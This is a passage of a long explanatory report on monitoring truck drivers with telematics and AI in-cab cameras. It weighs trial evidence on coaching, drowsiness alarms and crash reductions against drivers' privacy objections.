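# AI safety monitoring of truck drivers: crash evidence, worker resistance and lessons for oversight

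## What does monitoring in a truck cab record, and who sees it?

Driver monitoring in trucking uses sensors, cameras and software to record how a person handles a commercial truck and, in newer systems, what that person does in the cab. The carrier, the company that moves the freight, usually decides whether to install it, but US federal rules require electronic logging devices in most long-haul trucks. Carriers add other forms of monitoring to prevent crashes and to defend themselves in court after one. *Telematics report shows path to safer more cost effective fleets*, an article on a report by the group Together for Safer Roads, cites National Safety Council figures showing that more than 5,300 large trucks were in fatal crashes in 2023, and another 114,000 were in crashes that injured someone.

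### Four kinds of system

An electronic logging device (ELD) automatically records driving hours, which federal law limits. The log shows whether the driver stayed within those limits but contains little information about how well they drove. Drivers disliked the devices, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *How Telematics Can Improve a Truck Fleet's Operations* (2019), but the ELD mandate also made possible a much wider use of data, since a truck that already transmits its hours can transmit other data over the same link.

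Telematics is the general name for data on a truck's location, speed, braking and engine use. Guthrie, in *New ATRI research identifies key telematics performance measures for carriers*, reports on a September 2026 study by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation. The four safety measures that carriers most often took from telematics were critical events, speeding, risky driving behaviour and hard braking. Because telematics data contain no images, they can show that a truck slowed sharply at a certain place and time, but not whether the driver was reading a message or a car had cut in.

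Event recorders add video. *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains* (Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which one camera faces the road and another faces the driver. The device saves footage when a reading from its accelerometer, a sensor for changes in speed and direction, crosses a threshold, such as braking harder than 0.3 g. At 0.3 times the acceleration due to gravity (g), a truck loses about 6.6 mph every second, so it would take about nine seconds to stop from 60 mph.

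In AI cameras, the trigger is software that classifies images of the driver's face, eyes and hands. It can flag a phone in the driver's hand even when the truck is holding a steady speed in its lane and an accelerometer would register nothing. FreightWaves' *C.R. England adopts AI-powered driver-facing cameras* reported that the recorders the carrier chose in 2025 use computer vision to detect distraction, handheld phone use, missing seat belts and following too closely. One product often combines several of these functions. In *It's about safety, not a peep show* (2026), written for drivers, the lawyer Brad Klepper describes modern cameras as event-triggered and heavily reliant on AI.

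### Measuring drowsiness: PERCLOS

A single image can show a phone. Drowsiness is harder, because a photograph of closed eyes may have caught only a blink. Many researchers therefore use PERCLOS, the percentage of time in a set period that the eyes are nearly closed. The common definition sets "nearly closed" at 80% or more and the period at one minute:

PERCLOS = 100 × (seconds with the eyelids at least 80% closed) ÷ (seconds in the period)

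Suppose a driver's eyelids droop three times in a minute, for two, three and four seconds. That is nine seconds out of sixty, or a PERCLOS of 15%. If they don't droop again in the next two minutes, PERCLOS over the full three minutes is 5%, so a drowsiness figure means little unless the period it covers is also given.

The measure owes much of its reputation to a laboratory study that the US Federal Highway Administration summarized in *PERCLOS* in October 1998. Fourteen men stayed awake for 42 hours. Every two hours they spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light appeared, and the researchers counted lapses, the times a man failed to respond promptly. Trained scorers watched video of each man and rated how far his eyelids had closed. Glare ruined the recordings of four men. In the other ten, the correlation between PERCLOS and lapses per session ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 (1 would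 be a perfect match). On average, PERCLOS tracked lapses more closely than the brain-wave, blink and head-position devices in the same trial. It also did better than the men's own ratings of their sleepiness.

Agreement was weaker minute by minute than over a whole 20-minute session, which matters on the road because a truck at 60 mph covers a mile in a minute. The scorers were also people in a laboratory, whereas in a cab, software has to estimate eyelid closure from camera images in changing light.

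### From the sensor to the supervisor

When a driver on a highway looks down at a phone, then looks up and brakes hard for slowing traffic, the system may start an event because the accelerometer reading passes a threshold or because the classifier, which scores each image for "phone in hand", gives a score above a cut-off. Lowering either setting catches more risky moments but also more harmless ones.

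The system may then sound an alert in the cab. It also saves a clip, which includes the seconds before the trigger because the camera was already running. Clip lengths vary. Camden and colleagues give an example of 30 seconds before the trigger and 60 seconds after. When Swift Transportation began fitting cameras in 2015, its clips covered ten seconds on either side, according to *There's pressure in the industry to monitor truck drivers* (Morris, 2015).

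At Swift, the clip then went wirelessly to a database, where the camera vendor, Lytx, looked at it first. The first person to watch a driver's clip may therefore work for a company the driver has never dealt with. Swift received the clip for its own analysis if the event seemed significant.

An "event-based" system sends the carrier only noteworthy clips, but it may still monitor the cab continuously. Several systems do, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Truck Drivers do not like In-Cab Cameras, but they Provide Real Benefits* (2023), a summary of an ATRI report. Only a small percentage let someone outside the truck watch live, though drivers seem to think this is more common than it is. Recording formats and camera policies varied widely across the North American market in 2023, according to the same summary.

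Events that reach the carrier appear on a supervisor's dashboard, grouped by driver so that patterns are easier to see. Many carriers also turn the counts into a score. CarriersEdge, a company that sells driver training, observed in 2026 that camera metrics had replaced crashes and roadside violations as the default measure of safety among the carriers it follows. Its own software can assign a driver a refresher course without a supervisor's involvement, for example after five hard-braking events in a week.

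A supervisor usually then goes through the flagged events with the driver, which is called coaching. One vendor told Camden and colleagues that a coaching talk averaged ten minutes, that one manager oversaw 75 drivers, and that about a quarter of drivers needed coaching in the first two months, after which the share fell to 1%. At those rates, the manager would initially coach about nineteen drivers, for a little over three hours in total. The vendor had an interest in making the burden look light, and the figures predate today's AI cameras, which can flag many more kinds of behaviour.

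If the behaviour continues, the carrier may discipline the driver, with anything from a warning to dismissal. Software is also starting to handle some of the response to camera data. In June 2026 the vendor Netradyne introduced AI agents that automate it, describing the change as a move to "systems that actively drive what should happen next" (Lockridge (2026), in *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response to In-Cab Camera*).

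### An alert for the driver, or a record for the employer

When a monitoring system detects something, it can alert the driver, create a record, or do both. An alert is a sound, light or vibration in the cab, and if the system does nothing else, only the driver knows about it. A record is a clip, count or score that the carrier keeps and that other people can consult months later. A driver who hears a tone cannot tell from the tone alone whether a clip has gone to the office.

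The government's 1998 summary described a system that would display the driver's alertness, give warnings and use stimuli to wake the driver up. The video systems that Camden and colleagues describe save clips for use in coaching.

A mistaken alert briefly irritates the driver and, if it happens often, may reduce trust in the alarm, while a mistaken record can lower the driver's score or lead to a reprimand. But there is a safety argument for telling someone besides the driver. In a second laboratory experiment, four of the original fourteen men stayed awake for another 42 hours, this time with recorded messages and vibrations to rouse them. The stimuli did not markedly reduce lapses beyond the minute in which they came. The sample was very small, and the stimuli were not triggered by actual lapses, as a real alarm would be. Still, if a warning rouses a drowsy driver for only a minute or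 so, a carrier has some reason to want a dispatcher to know as well.

In a lawsuit, the injured party's lawyers can also obtain driver-facing footage through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *How driver facing cameras can help or hinder legal cases*, lawyers told ATRI that a history of coaching that failed to correct a driver's habit can become evidence against the carrier. ATRI therefore advises carriers to keep fewer records. *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024) recommends that they not classify false triggers as events, switch off driver-facing cameras when the truck is in park, and delete reviewed footage that shows no incident.

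### Who takes part, and what each wants

Carriers want fewer crashes and evidence they can use in lawsuits. They especially fear "nuclear" verdicts, jury awards large enough to close a company, which FreightWaves' *Inward-facing cameras gain ground as drivers grumble* identified in 2022 as a reason for the rapid spread of driver-facing cameras. Legal experts in ATRI's survey estimated that driver-facing footage exonerated the driver in 49% of cases and proved negligence in 39%. For road-facing footage, the estimates were 63% and 36%, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. By these estimates, the less intrusive road-facing camera was more useful to the defence.

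Vendors sell hardware, but mainly they sell subscriptions. Camden and colleagues obtained prices of $20 to $60 a month per system, at which a carrier with 1,000 trucks would pay $240,000 to $720,000 a year. More than three dozen companies were competing for this business in North America by 2023.

Insurers want the data to price risk and settle claims. In ATRI's survey, no insurers required driver-facing cameras and only 21% offered a premium discount for them, while 35% required road-facing cameras. Insurers' demand for data has probably grown since. Underwriters have long relied on a fleet's past losses, but Wilhelm (2026) writes in *Beyond safety* that this is changing quickly as telematics spreads.

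For employed drivers, a camera is most useful for proving that a crash was someone else's fault. Many sleep and eat in the cab, and they rate driver-facing cameras very low. Unions, where drivers have them, bargain over when the carrier may watch and whether it can use a clip to support discipline. Owner-operators, who own their trucks and work under contract, can buy a camera and keep the footage themselves. Dean Croke, an analyst and truck owner, said in FreightWaves' *Smaller fleets resist dash cams despite their exoneration of drivers* that most owner-operators he knows "would never leave home without a dash cam". Whether a driver is monitored can also depend on who owns the truck. Swift operated more than 18,000 trucks in 2015 but at first put cameras only in the 6,000 or so that it owned directly.

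Regulators want fewer deaths and compliance with the limits on driving hours. In addition to the ELD mandate, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration sponsors TechCelerate Now, a programme on advanced safety technology. Its research team, according to ATRI's *Highlighted Research*, includes organisations tied to both the carriers' trade association and the owner-operators' association.

Most people in all three groups thought the safety director should watch the footage, including 64% of drivers, 83% of legal experts and 61% of insurers. Fewer supported giving drivers access to their own footage. The share was 47% among drivers, according to Wendt (2023), in *Truck Drivers Mistrust Driver-Facing Cameras*, and about 40% in each of the other two groups.

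### How common the cameras are

Nearly 90% of fleets surveyed by the vendor SambaSafety used telematics (Howell, 2026, *Which Fleet Types Have the Highest Severe Speeding Rates?*), though the survey covered many kinds of fleets, not only freight.

A minority of truck fleets use driver-facing cameras, but the share is growing quickly. In the best recent survey, run by the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking in 2025, 35% of truck fleets had dual-facing cameras, which film both the road and the driver. The share was 25% or less in each of the three previous years. In-cab cameras of any type were in 63% of fleets, up from about half. In a 2019–20 telephone survey of 200 US trucking fleets, 44% had video cameras of some type on at least some of their trucks (FreightWaves' *Survey finds high number of fleets running in-cab cameras*).

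Other published figures measure different things. ATRI's often-quoted 32% is a share of the drivers it surveyed, not of fleets. Penske Truck Leasing's *Fleets Continue to Successfully Adopt Onboard Safety Technology* cites 80% for in-cab cameras among private fleets, which carry their own company's goods, but doesn't say which way the cameras point. The consultancy Berg Insight's estimate of almost 7.6 million active video systems in North America in 2025, which Computer Weekly reported, covers all types of commercial vehicle. At the low end, only 25% of finalists in an annual contest for good trucking employers had inward-facing cameras in 2026, though all had road-facing ones, according to Best Fleets to Drive For's *How the Best Fleets Innovate in 2026*. Those carriers compete on how well they treat drivers, so they are not a cross-section of the industry.

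The share of fleets using cameras can also understate the share of drivers on camera, because a carrier with ten trucks counts as much as one with ten thousand. Several of the largest carriers have adopted driver-facing cameras. J.B. Hunt has them across its whole fleet, and C.R. England announced in 2025 that it would install them in all 3,500 of its trucks. *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that in June 2026 ATRI began asking carriers that had fully deployed such cameras for their safety figures from one year before and one year after deployment.

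## Does monitoring change how truck drivers drive?

Drivers take fewer of the risks that a monitoring system counts after a supervisor reviews their recorded events with them, at least for some months. The evidence that a light or tone in the cab alone can reduce risky driving is weak for phone use and seat belts but much stronger for drowsiness. Most of the evidence comes from trials between 2007 and 2015, before today's AI cameras. Researchers counted risky behaviour rather than crashes, because a few dozen trucks have too few crashes in a few months to compare.

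### Feedback and coaching at two carriers

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking in the US, paid for an early trial by Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) reports the results. The trial involved two carriers. Carrier A was a long-haul company in the Southeast that moved dry goods, and Carrier B made local deliveries of drinks and paper goods in the Northwest.

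At each carrier, 50 trucks had two-camera event recorders from the vendor DriveCam. The recorders saved a twelve-second clip when acceleration reached a threshold, such as 0.5 g. For the first four weeks, neither drivers nor managers got feedback. For the next thirteen weeks, a light flashed in the cab each time the recorder saved a clip, and managers could watch the clips and coach the drivers.

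Events fell 38.1% at Carrier A, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and 52.2% at Carrier B, from 4.0 to 1.9. Both results were statistically significant, though Carrier A's only barely. If feedback had no effect, chance would still produce a change that large slightly less than one time in twenty. Severe events also fell, by 59.1% at Carrier A and 44.4% at Carrier B, but there were only 44 in the whole trial, too few to rule out chance.

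The main weakness is that neither carrier had a control group, meaning drivers who carried on without feedback over the same weeks. If the weather improved or the routes changed, events might have fallen anyway. The results also cover only 77 of the 100 drivers, since the others left, withdrew, had faulty recorders or did not meet the criteria for analysis. DriveCam's own analysts scored the clips, although the company did not pay for the trial, which Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi, in *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, call an independent evaluation. (Ajayi worked for FMCSA.)

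Drivers knew about the cameras from the start, and the recorders had been in the trucks for several weeks before the count began. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding feedback to a camera already in place, and would miss any improvement in driving caused by the camera alone.

It is also unclear how much the coaching mattered. The researchers sent drivers a questionnaire after coaching sessions. In eight of the ten replies from Carrier A, the driver had watched the video with the manager. At Carrier B this was true of one reply in fourteen, and drivers there rated the sessions as moderately negative. Managers at Carrier B had mostly just sent messages, such as a reminder to wear a seat belt, to every driver in the trial over the dispatch system. Yet events fell further at Carrier B. Hickman and Hanowski concluded that some general feedback, and the knowledge that someone was watching,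 had apparently been enough to reduce events. Carrier B also started with twice as many events per mile, so it had more room to improve.

At Carrier A, Hickman and Hanowski compared the 13 drivers who had watched a clip with a manager and the 23 who had not. Events fell by 42.4% in the coached group and 34.1% in the other. Only the first drop was statistically significant, which they took as a sign that video coaching worked. But with groups this small, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. Severe events fell by 75.5% among the coached drivers and rose slightly among the rest, but at the published rates, the coached drivers had only about half a dozen severe events between them in the first four weeks.

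### Drivers who learn to "drive softer"

A recorder triggered by an accelerometer saves video of a driver using a phone only if the truck brakes or swerves hard at the same time. Suppose a driver is on the phone in one out of ten such moments. If the recorder saves 40 clips in a month, four show phone use. The driver then learns to brake more gently, and the next month the recorder saves 20 clips, two of them showing phone use. Recorded phone events have halved, but the driver uses the phone as much as before.

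*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes this as drivers learning to "drive softer". As drivers softened, the vendor in the study normally made the recorders more sensitive so that supervisors would still have clips for coaching. This is reasonable for coaching, but it makes the counts hard to compare over time, because a stop too gentle to trigger a clip in March may trigger one in June.

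Bell and her colleagues, most of whom worked for the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, had the vendor collect a second set of clips for research. The threshold for these clips stayed the same throughout the study and was more sensitive than the vendor's usual setting. In a medium-duty truck, braking at 0.236 g, which reduces speed by about 5 mph every second, was enough to produce a clip. The vendor's system randomly selected one clip per vehicle from each day's clips.

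Trained reviewers then checked each sampled clip for about 60 behaviours and scored its severity from 0 to 4. The main measure was the share of clips that scored 3 or 4, either for one serious fault, such as texting, or for several lesser ones together. In the example above, the phone would appear in 10% of clips in both months, so the driver's gentler braking would not look like a drop in phone use. The method still misses a driver who uses the phone only on smooth, steady stretches of road, where nothing triggers a clip.

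The study ran from April 2012 to July 2014, with 315 vehicles at 20 sites in 12 states. About half were pickups that technicians drove to oil and gas operations. The rest were refrigerated box trucks that supplied convenience stores, so the study did not cover long-haul trucking. All the vehicles had cameras, and at first no drivers got individual feedback. Some sites then used lights in the cab, which changed from green to flashing yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre, and later added coaching. Other sites started with both lights and coaching and later used only the lights. Control sites had neither.

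In the coaching periods, supervisors aimed to meet weekly with any driver who had a serious event, and they coached 88% of those drivers at least once. The researchers assigned the oil and gas sites to groups at random, but not the trucking sites.

Bell and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of risky clips divided by the number of other clips. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds changed by the same proportion as in the control group, and a lower ratio means they improved more. The ratio was 0.52 for lights plus coaching (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82) and 0.86 for lights alone (0.51 to 1.43). The interval for lights alone runs from a near-halving of the odds to a 43% rise, relative to the control group, so the study did not establish whether lights alone worked.

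The lights were also at a disadvantage because they responded only to harsh manoeuvres, while the reviewers looked for phone use, other distractions and seat belt use as well. A driver texting on a straight road would have seen a green light.

With coaching, the share of risky clips fell from 10.5% to 6.0%, a drop of 43%. In the control group, where drivers received only a weekly graph of their whole site's performance, it fell from 12.6% to 9.8%, a drop of 22%. In a simple before-and-after study with no control group, the whole 43% drop would have looked like an effect of coaching. Hickman and Hanowski's figures of 38.1% and 52.2% may include some improvement like that in the control group.

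The counts of clips also suggest a smaller benefit from coaching than the published odds ratio. Without any statistical adjustment, they give:

Coached drivers: (1,024 ÷ 16,035) ÷ (628 ÷ 5,353) = 0.54

Control drivers: (1,006 ÷ 9,231) ÷ (292 ÷ 2,029) = 0.76

Ratio of the two: 0.54 ÷ 0.76 = about 0.72

Bell and colleagues' model adjusts for repeated clips from the same vehicle, which may explain part of the gap between 0.72 and 0.52. Coaching has the better result on both figures, but its benefit may be closer to a quarter than a half.

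The improvement continued after the feedback ended. In the last period, with no lights or coaching, risky clips fell further, to 4.8%, compared with 10.6% in the control group. For seat belts, the advantage over the control group was no longer statistically significant. The cameras were still in the cabs, though, and drivers may have assumed supervisors were still watching.

AI cameras avoid part of the "drive softer" problem because they can flag a phone even when the truck is moving smoothly. But if a vendor updates the classifier, or a carrier changes the score at which clips are saved, the number of phone events can rise or fall while drivers behave exactly as before. A fall in recorded events is therefore poor evidence that drivers have changed unless the classifier and the cutoff score stayed the same.

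### Speed and seat-belt alerts without video

*Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition* (2016) reports more mixed results for waySmart, a system without cameras. The device compared the truck's speed with a map of speed limits and used a sensor to tell whether the seat belt was fastened. If the driver went 5 mph or more over the limit, or drove without a belt, a recorded voice in the cab gave a warning. The device recorded a violation and sent it to the carrier only if the driver didn't slow down or buckle up within 15 seconds.

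Researchers from the Virginia Tech institute also put their own cameras and sensors in the trucks, so they could count safety-critical events without relying on the device under test. These events were crashes, near-crashes and lesser conflicts, and in this trial also curb strikes and unintended lane departures. The researchers analysed 1.2 million miles of driving by 17 drivers, who drove for two months without warnings and then for up to four months with them.

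In the first two weeks of warnings, speeding violations fell by 37% and seat-belt violations by 56%. Safety-critical events hardly changed, going from 2.7 to 2.6 per 10,000 miles. The rate of events in which the truck driver was at fault, excluding curb strikes, fell from 1.4 to 1.1, but that could have been chance. The trial had so few drivers that it could also have missed a modest benefit.

Another likely reason for the flat result is that the device gave drivers little feedback on the kind of driving that leads to a near-crash. It recorded only 30 harsh manoeuvres in the 1.2 million miles. Most of its feedback concerned speed and seat belts, and wearing a seat belt does not prevent a crash. Of the seat-belt violations the researchers checked, 85% happened in parking lots. A carrier could therefore halve its violations and still have about as many near-crashes as before.

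The trial also suggests that speeding rises again when coaching fades. The average speeding rate fell from 29 violations per 1,000 miles to about 11 after eight weeks of warnings, then climbed to almost 23 by the seventeenth and eighteenth weeks. FMCSA reports that managers coached drivers actively at first but less over time, and describes the later rate as close to the starting rate.

That description is a little too bleak. Only seven drivers had data for those last two weeks, and they were still speeding about 28% less often than before the warnings, when they averaged 31 violations per 1,000 miles. The difference was not statistically significant.

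Seat-belt violations stayed low, at 1.9 per 1,000 miles in the final two weeks of data, down from an original average of 11.1. Voice warnings for both speed and seat belts continued throughout. Seat-belt violations may have stayed low because a driver who has fastened the belt has nothing more to do, whereas obeying a speed warning makes every trip longer. The trial cannot show whether this is right, because no group received warnings without coaching.

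Seat-belt figures can be unreliable because a driver can fool the sensor. Bell and colleagues mention an earlier study of ambulance drivers who may have fastened their belts behind their backs. In the FMCSA trial, the researchers checked for this on video, and the most serious problem they found was a loose shoulder belt, in 33 of 449 samples.

### The timing of coaching

FMCSA also sponsored a much larger test of video monitoring, again by the Virginia Tech institute. FMCSA's *Onboard Monitoring System Field Operational Test* (2016) describes about 200 vehicles with SmartDrive recorders at two trucking fleets and two bus companies. Data collection ran from 2011 to May 2015. According to FMCSA's *Performance Assessment of an Onboard Monitoring System for CMV Drivers* (2016), the main aim was to find out whether recording safety-critical events and then coaching drivers about them led to safer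 driving. The researchers also wanted to know whether any improvement would last.

In November 2022, Susan Soccolich, a researcher at the institute, presented results that bear on both questions. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), her data covered seven fleets, 116 vehicles and 354 drivers, who drove 3.8 million miles. Those numbers do not match FMCSA's description of its field test, so she may have used a different selection of the data or a different study.

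The drivers drove for one month without feedback, nine months with feedback and coaching, and two months after the researchers withdrew the system. During the nine months, high-severity events fell by 64% at one fleet and 37% at the other. In the two months after withdrawal, they were down by 73% and 69%, apparently compared with the first month. Coaching had more effect when it came within a week of the event and less when it was sporadic.

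The finding on timing makes sense, because drivers are more likely to remember a recent event. But unless the researchers randomly assigned prompt coaching, the finding may partly reflect other differences between carriers, because those that coach promptly may also schedule their drivers more sensibly or pick better supervisors. The article gives percentages for only two of the seven fleets. The 2010 trial doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Carrier B improved more than Carrier A, even though its sessions took place an average of 10.1 days after the event, compared with 5.8 days for Carrier A.

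### Alarms for drowsiness

Drowsy drivers may need a warning more than speeding drivers do, because drivers can check their speed on the speedometer but are poor judges of when they are about to fall asleep.

Researchers at Monash University in Melbourne published the best-known field evidence in 2017. They analysed records from a large Australian freight company that had fitted cameras made by Seeing Machines, a vendor of driver-monitoring systems. The records began in 2011 and covered 342 trucks and nearly 80 million kilometres. When the software detected signs of drowsiness, such as eyes closed for at least 1.5 seconds, it sent a three-second video to the vendor's monitoring centre, where a person decided whether the driver was fatigued.

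The company used the system in three phases. In the silent phase, the camera recorded events but nobody told the driver or the company. In the next phase, a sound and a vibrating seat alerted the driver. In the last phase, the monitoring centre also contacted the company's dispatchers as soon as it confirmed an event. The dispatchers could then call the driver, suggest a break or send a replacement driver.

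| Phase | Confirmed fatigue events per 1,000 hours of driving | Reduction from the silent phase, after adjustment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Silent | 56 | – |
| Alarm in the cab | 17.9 | 66.2% |
| Alarm plus report to the company | 1.3 | 94.4% |

Drivers had a confirmed event about once every 18 hours in the silent phase, once every 56 hours with the alarm, and once every 770 hours when the company also knew. Events also came later in the trip. The average event lasted 2.3 seconds with the alarm alone, compared with 2.5 seconds in the silent phase.

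There are reasons to be careful with these very large effects. Seeing Machines paid for the research, one of the authors had become its chief scientific officer in 2014, and its staff decided which events counted as fatigue. The researchers thought any bias was small, partly because the company would face legal risk if it missed dangerous events and partly because its customers could check the footage.

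A more basic problem is that the phases came one after another, with no control group, while the freight company was adding trucks and running its own fatigue programme. Only 16 trucks went through all three phases, but their reductions were at least as large, at 69% and 97%, so the changing mix of trucks probably does not explain the result. However, the researchers did not know who was driving or what the dispatchers did after a call. If dispatchers often took tired drivers off the road, some of the improvement in the last phase came from having fewer tired people at the wheel.

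A later randomised Australian trial tested the alarm more rigorously by comparing fleet drivers with and without it. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), an article by an Australian motoring organisation, reports that fatigue events were 55% lower with alarms from Guardian, the Seeing Machines product. Hard braking fell by 48% and hard cornering by 34%. A second device, Optalert, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half and harsh braking by a similar amount. A car's built-in lane-departure warning made no difference to drowsiness or dangerous driving.

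Motoring clubs, rather than a vendor, paid for the research programme behind this trial and chose the research teams by competition, according to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*. Random assignment also makes it less likely that a company's other safety measures explain the result. However, the NRMA's article doesn't give the number of drivers or a margin of error, and the reference to a car's built-in warning suggests that some drivers were not in heavy trucks. Still, the reduction of about 55% is not far from the 66% that the Monash researchers found for the alarm alone.

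The Australian trial also suggests that an alarm can help by prompting a driver to stop, even if the sound doesn't keep the driver alert for long. The startling effect might fade within a minute or so, as in the small 1998 experiment. But NRMA reports that drivers with Optalert chose to nap more often and those with Guardian drank slightly more caffeine, although the researchers had not told them to manage their fatigue.

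### How much depends on a supervisor

In the Virginia Tech institute's study of oilfield workers, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50% after the workers learned about the monitoring and received coaching, according to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020). Andrew Miller of the institute said the systems "weren't necessarily effective on their own" and that behaviour changed with "some sort of accountability", which comes close to saying that monitoring works mainly because a supervisor finds out. But in this study, as in most of the others, two things changed at once, so the percentages do not separate the effect of coaching from the effect of knowing about the device.

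Only two of the field studies separate the effect of an alert in the cab from the effect of a supervisor getting involved. Bell and colleagues found that the odds of risky driving fell further with lights and coaching than with lights alone (odds ratio 0.61). After dispatchers at the Australian freight company began receiving reports, fatigue events fell 83% from their level with the alarm alone.

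For drowsiness, though, the alarm accounted for 66 of the 94 percentage points by which fatigue events fell, or 70% of the decline. Reporting to the company then removed about five out of six of the remaining events, so a carrier could accurately cite the result as evidence that the alarm works or that it is not enough.

Other evidence suggests that drivers can improve without a supervisor. Bell and colleagues list three earlier workplace studies in which drivers received sounds, lights or reports about their own driving, with no supervisor involved in the feedback. All three found at least some improvement. But a study of 21 Belgian truck drivers found no significant difference in the number of risky events across four phases of monitoring, the last of which added feedback and game-like features in a phone app. These studies are small and tested different devices, and together they don't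 give a clear answer.

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that alerts only give drivers information, while supervisors can also give them a reason to change their behavior. An alert helps a driver who has not noticed how sleepy they are, because they already want to stay awake. A driver who is texting already knows it, so an alert adds little, but a supervisor can persuade them to stop, embarrass them or make them fear for their job. This would explain why alarms worked well against drowsiness and why speeding gradually rose again when coaching lapsed, though none of the trials was designed to test it.

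What supervisors did also varied a great deal. In Bell's study, they reviewed video with drivers in private. At the Australian company, a dispatcher could intervene during the trip, while at Carrier B most drivers got only a general message. The number of events at Carrier B still fell by half. If the message helped cause that fall, knowing that the company is watching may matter more than the quality of the coaching. But without a control group, there is no way to tell whether the message helped or the fall had some other cause.

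### Why this makes the dispute harder

The Australian trial suggests that a system that warns drowsy drivers in the cab and keeps no record would do a lot of good. For phone use and speeding, the studies suggest that part of the benefit depends on someone at the company seeing the data. Many drivers object to that, but if carriers compromised by using only in-cab alerts, they would probably lose some of the benefit.

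Drivers already objected on privacy grounds in the 2010 trial, and FMCSA reported that privacy was among the most common subjects of their comments. They could cover the camera when they slept in the cab, but the recorder stayed on and could still pick up sound.

Carriers can point out that an alarm that alerts only the driver leaves a lot of danger. At the Australian company, drivers with the alarm alone still had a confirmed fatigue event about every 56 hours, and a truck can travel a long way in the two seconds its driver's eyes are shut. A dispatcher who knows about the event can arrange for the truck to stop, so it is hard to argue that the company should not be told when a driver is falling asleep.

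But drivers can find support in the same research, because none of these trials tested whether disciplining them, or using clips to dismiss them, makes driving safer. The supervisors in Bell's study were trained to keep the sessions positive, like a coach "going over game films" with an athlete, and the researchers did not know what rewards or penalties followed.

The results also don't show that a carrier needs to keep everything it records. The waySmart device gave drivers 15 seconds to correct themselves before it reported them, and speeding and seat-belt violations still fell. The Australian dispatchers needed to know about a drowsy driver within minutes, which justifies alerting them quickly much more than it justifies keeping the video for months.

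## Have crashes fallen?

Cameras and coaching have probably prevented some truck crashes, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many. The best-known American estimates are based on a fall in recorded events and the assumption that crashes would fall by the same proportion. Camera vendors publish figures for actual crashes, but they don't compare their customers with similar carriers that had no cameras.

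### From events to crashes

Halving a carrier's hard stops may not halve the crashes that come from them, because some events are much more closely linked to crashes than others. CCJ's *Report shows driver behavior is top factor in collisions* gives data from the vendor Motive in which drivers who had a collision in October 2025 were 25% more likely to corner hard or swerve but only 7% more likely to speed. On those figures, a count of speeding events does little to distinguish drivers who crashed from the rest. Speeding still matters, because it makes a crash worse.

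Many truck crashes also have causes other than the truck driver's mistakes. Using US crash records for 2010 to 2015, Camden and colleagues counted about 121,000 crashes a year that a truck driver's error had probably caused. These made up 36% of all police-reported truck crashes, but only about 15% of fatal ones. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers left out crashes involving alcohol or bad weather, and collisions at junctions where the records did not show who was at fault. Still, a camera that corrected every mistake by truck drivers would not prevent a large share of crashes.

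### The AAA Foundation's estimate

Camden and colleagues made that count in a 2017 review for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by motoring clubs. They wanted to know whether the benefits would exceed the costs if every large US truck had video monitoring. They found only two empirical studies of crash reductions, plus eight case studies on vendors' websites.

The first, Hickman and Hanowski's trial at two carriers, counted events. The second applied a result from that trial to national crash records. Neither compared crashes before and after a carrier installed cameras. Hickman worked on both studies and on the foundation's review, so the evidence came largely from one research group.

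The researchers had no measured crash reduction, so they asked a six-person panel to estimate one. The panel, which included people from a carrier, an insurer, a vendor and the federal road safety agency, chose a low figure of 20% and a high figure of 52.2%. The high figure is the fall in recorded events at Carrier B in the 2010 trial, used as if it were a fall in crashes. The panel also drew on carriers' own cautious estimates to set the low figure.

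The rest is mostly multiplication:

Yearly benefit = preventable crashes × assumed reduction × average cost of a crash

If cameras were 20% effective, they would prevent about 24,000 crashes and 112 deaths a year. At 52.2%, they would prevent about 63,000 crashes and 293 deaths. The researchers applied the same percentage to minor and fatal crashes because they had no data that separated the two.

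They then compared the benefits with the costs. At an average price of $525 per truck plus $40 a month, the benefits were 1.73 times the costs with the low figure and 4.51 times with the high one. The second ratio is larger only because 52.2 is 2.6 times 20. The same arithmetic gives a break-even point:

20% ÷ 1.73 = 11.6%

So cameras would repay their cost to society if they prevented about one in nine of the preventable crashes. This low threshold is the analysis's best argument for cameras. The one-in-nine figure assumes a life is valued at $9.4 million, the US government's figure at the time. In another calculation, which used $5.3 million, the break-even point rises to about 18.5%.

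The costs cover equipment, training and coaching, but not drivers' loss of privacy. The benefits leave out savings on lawsuits and any crashes that police did not record.

### The claim of 801 lives a year

The second study is the source of a much larger claim, that video monitoring could save about 800 lives a year in the United States. *Study Says Video-Based Safety System Could Cut Fatalities 20%* (Lockridge, 2014) reports that Lytx, the vendor formerly called DriveCam, commissioned the study.

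Soccolich and Hickman (2014), in *Potential Reduction in Large Truck and Bus Traffic Fatalities and Injuries*, worked from a government sample of police crash reports. They picked out the crashes that a truck or bus driver could have prevented, and assumed that the DriveCam programme would stop 75.5% of them:

Share of crashes prevented = 0.755 × (preventable crashes in the sample ÷ all truck and bus crashes in the sample)

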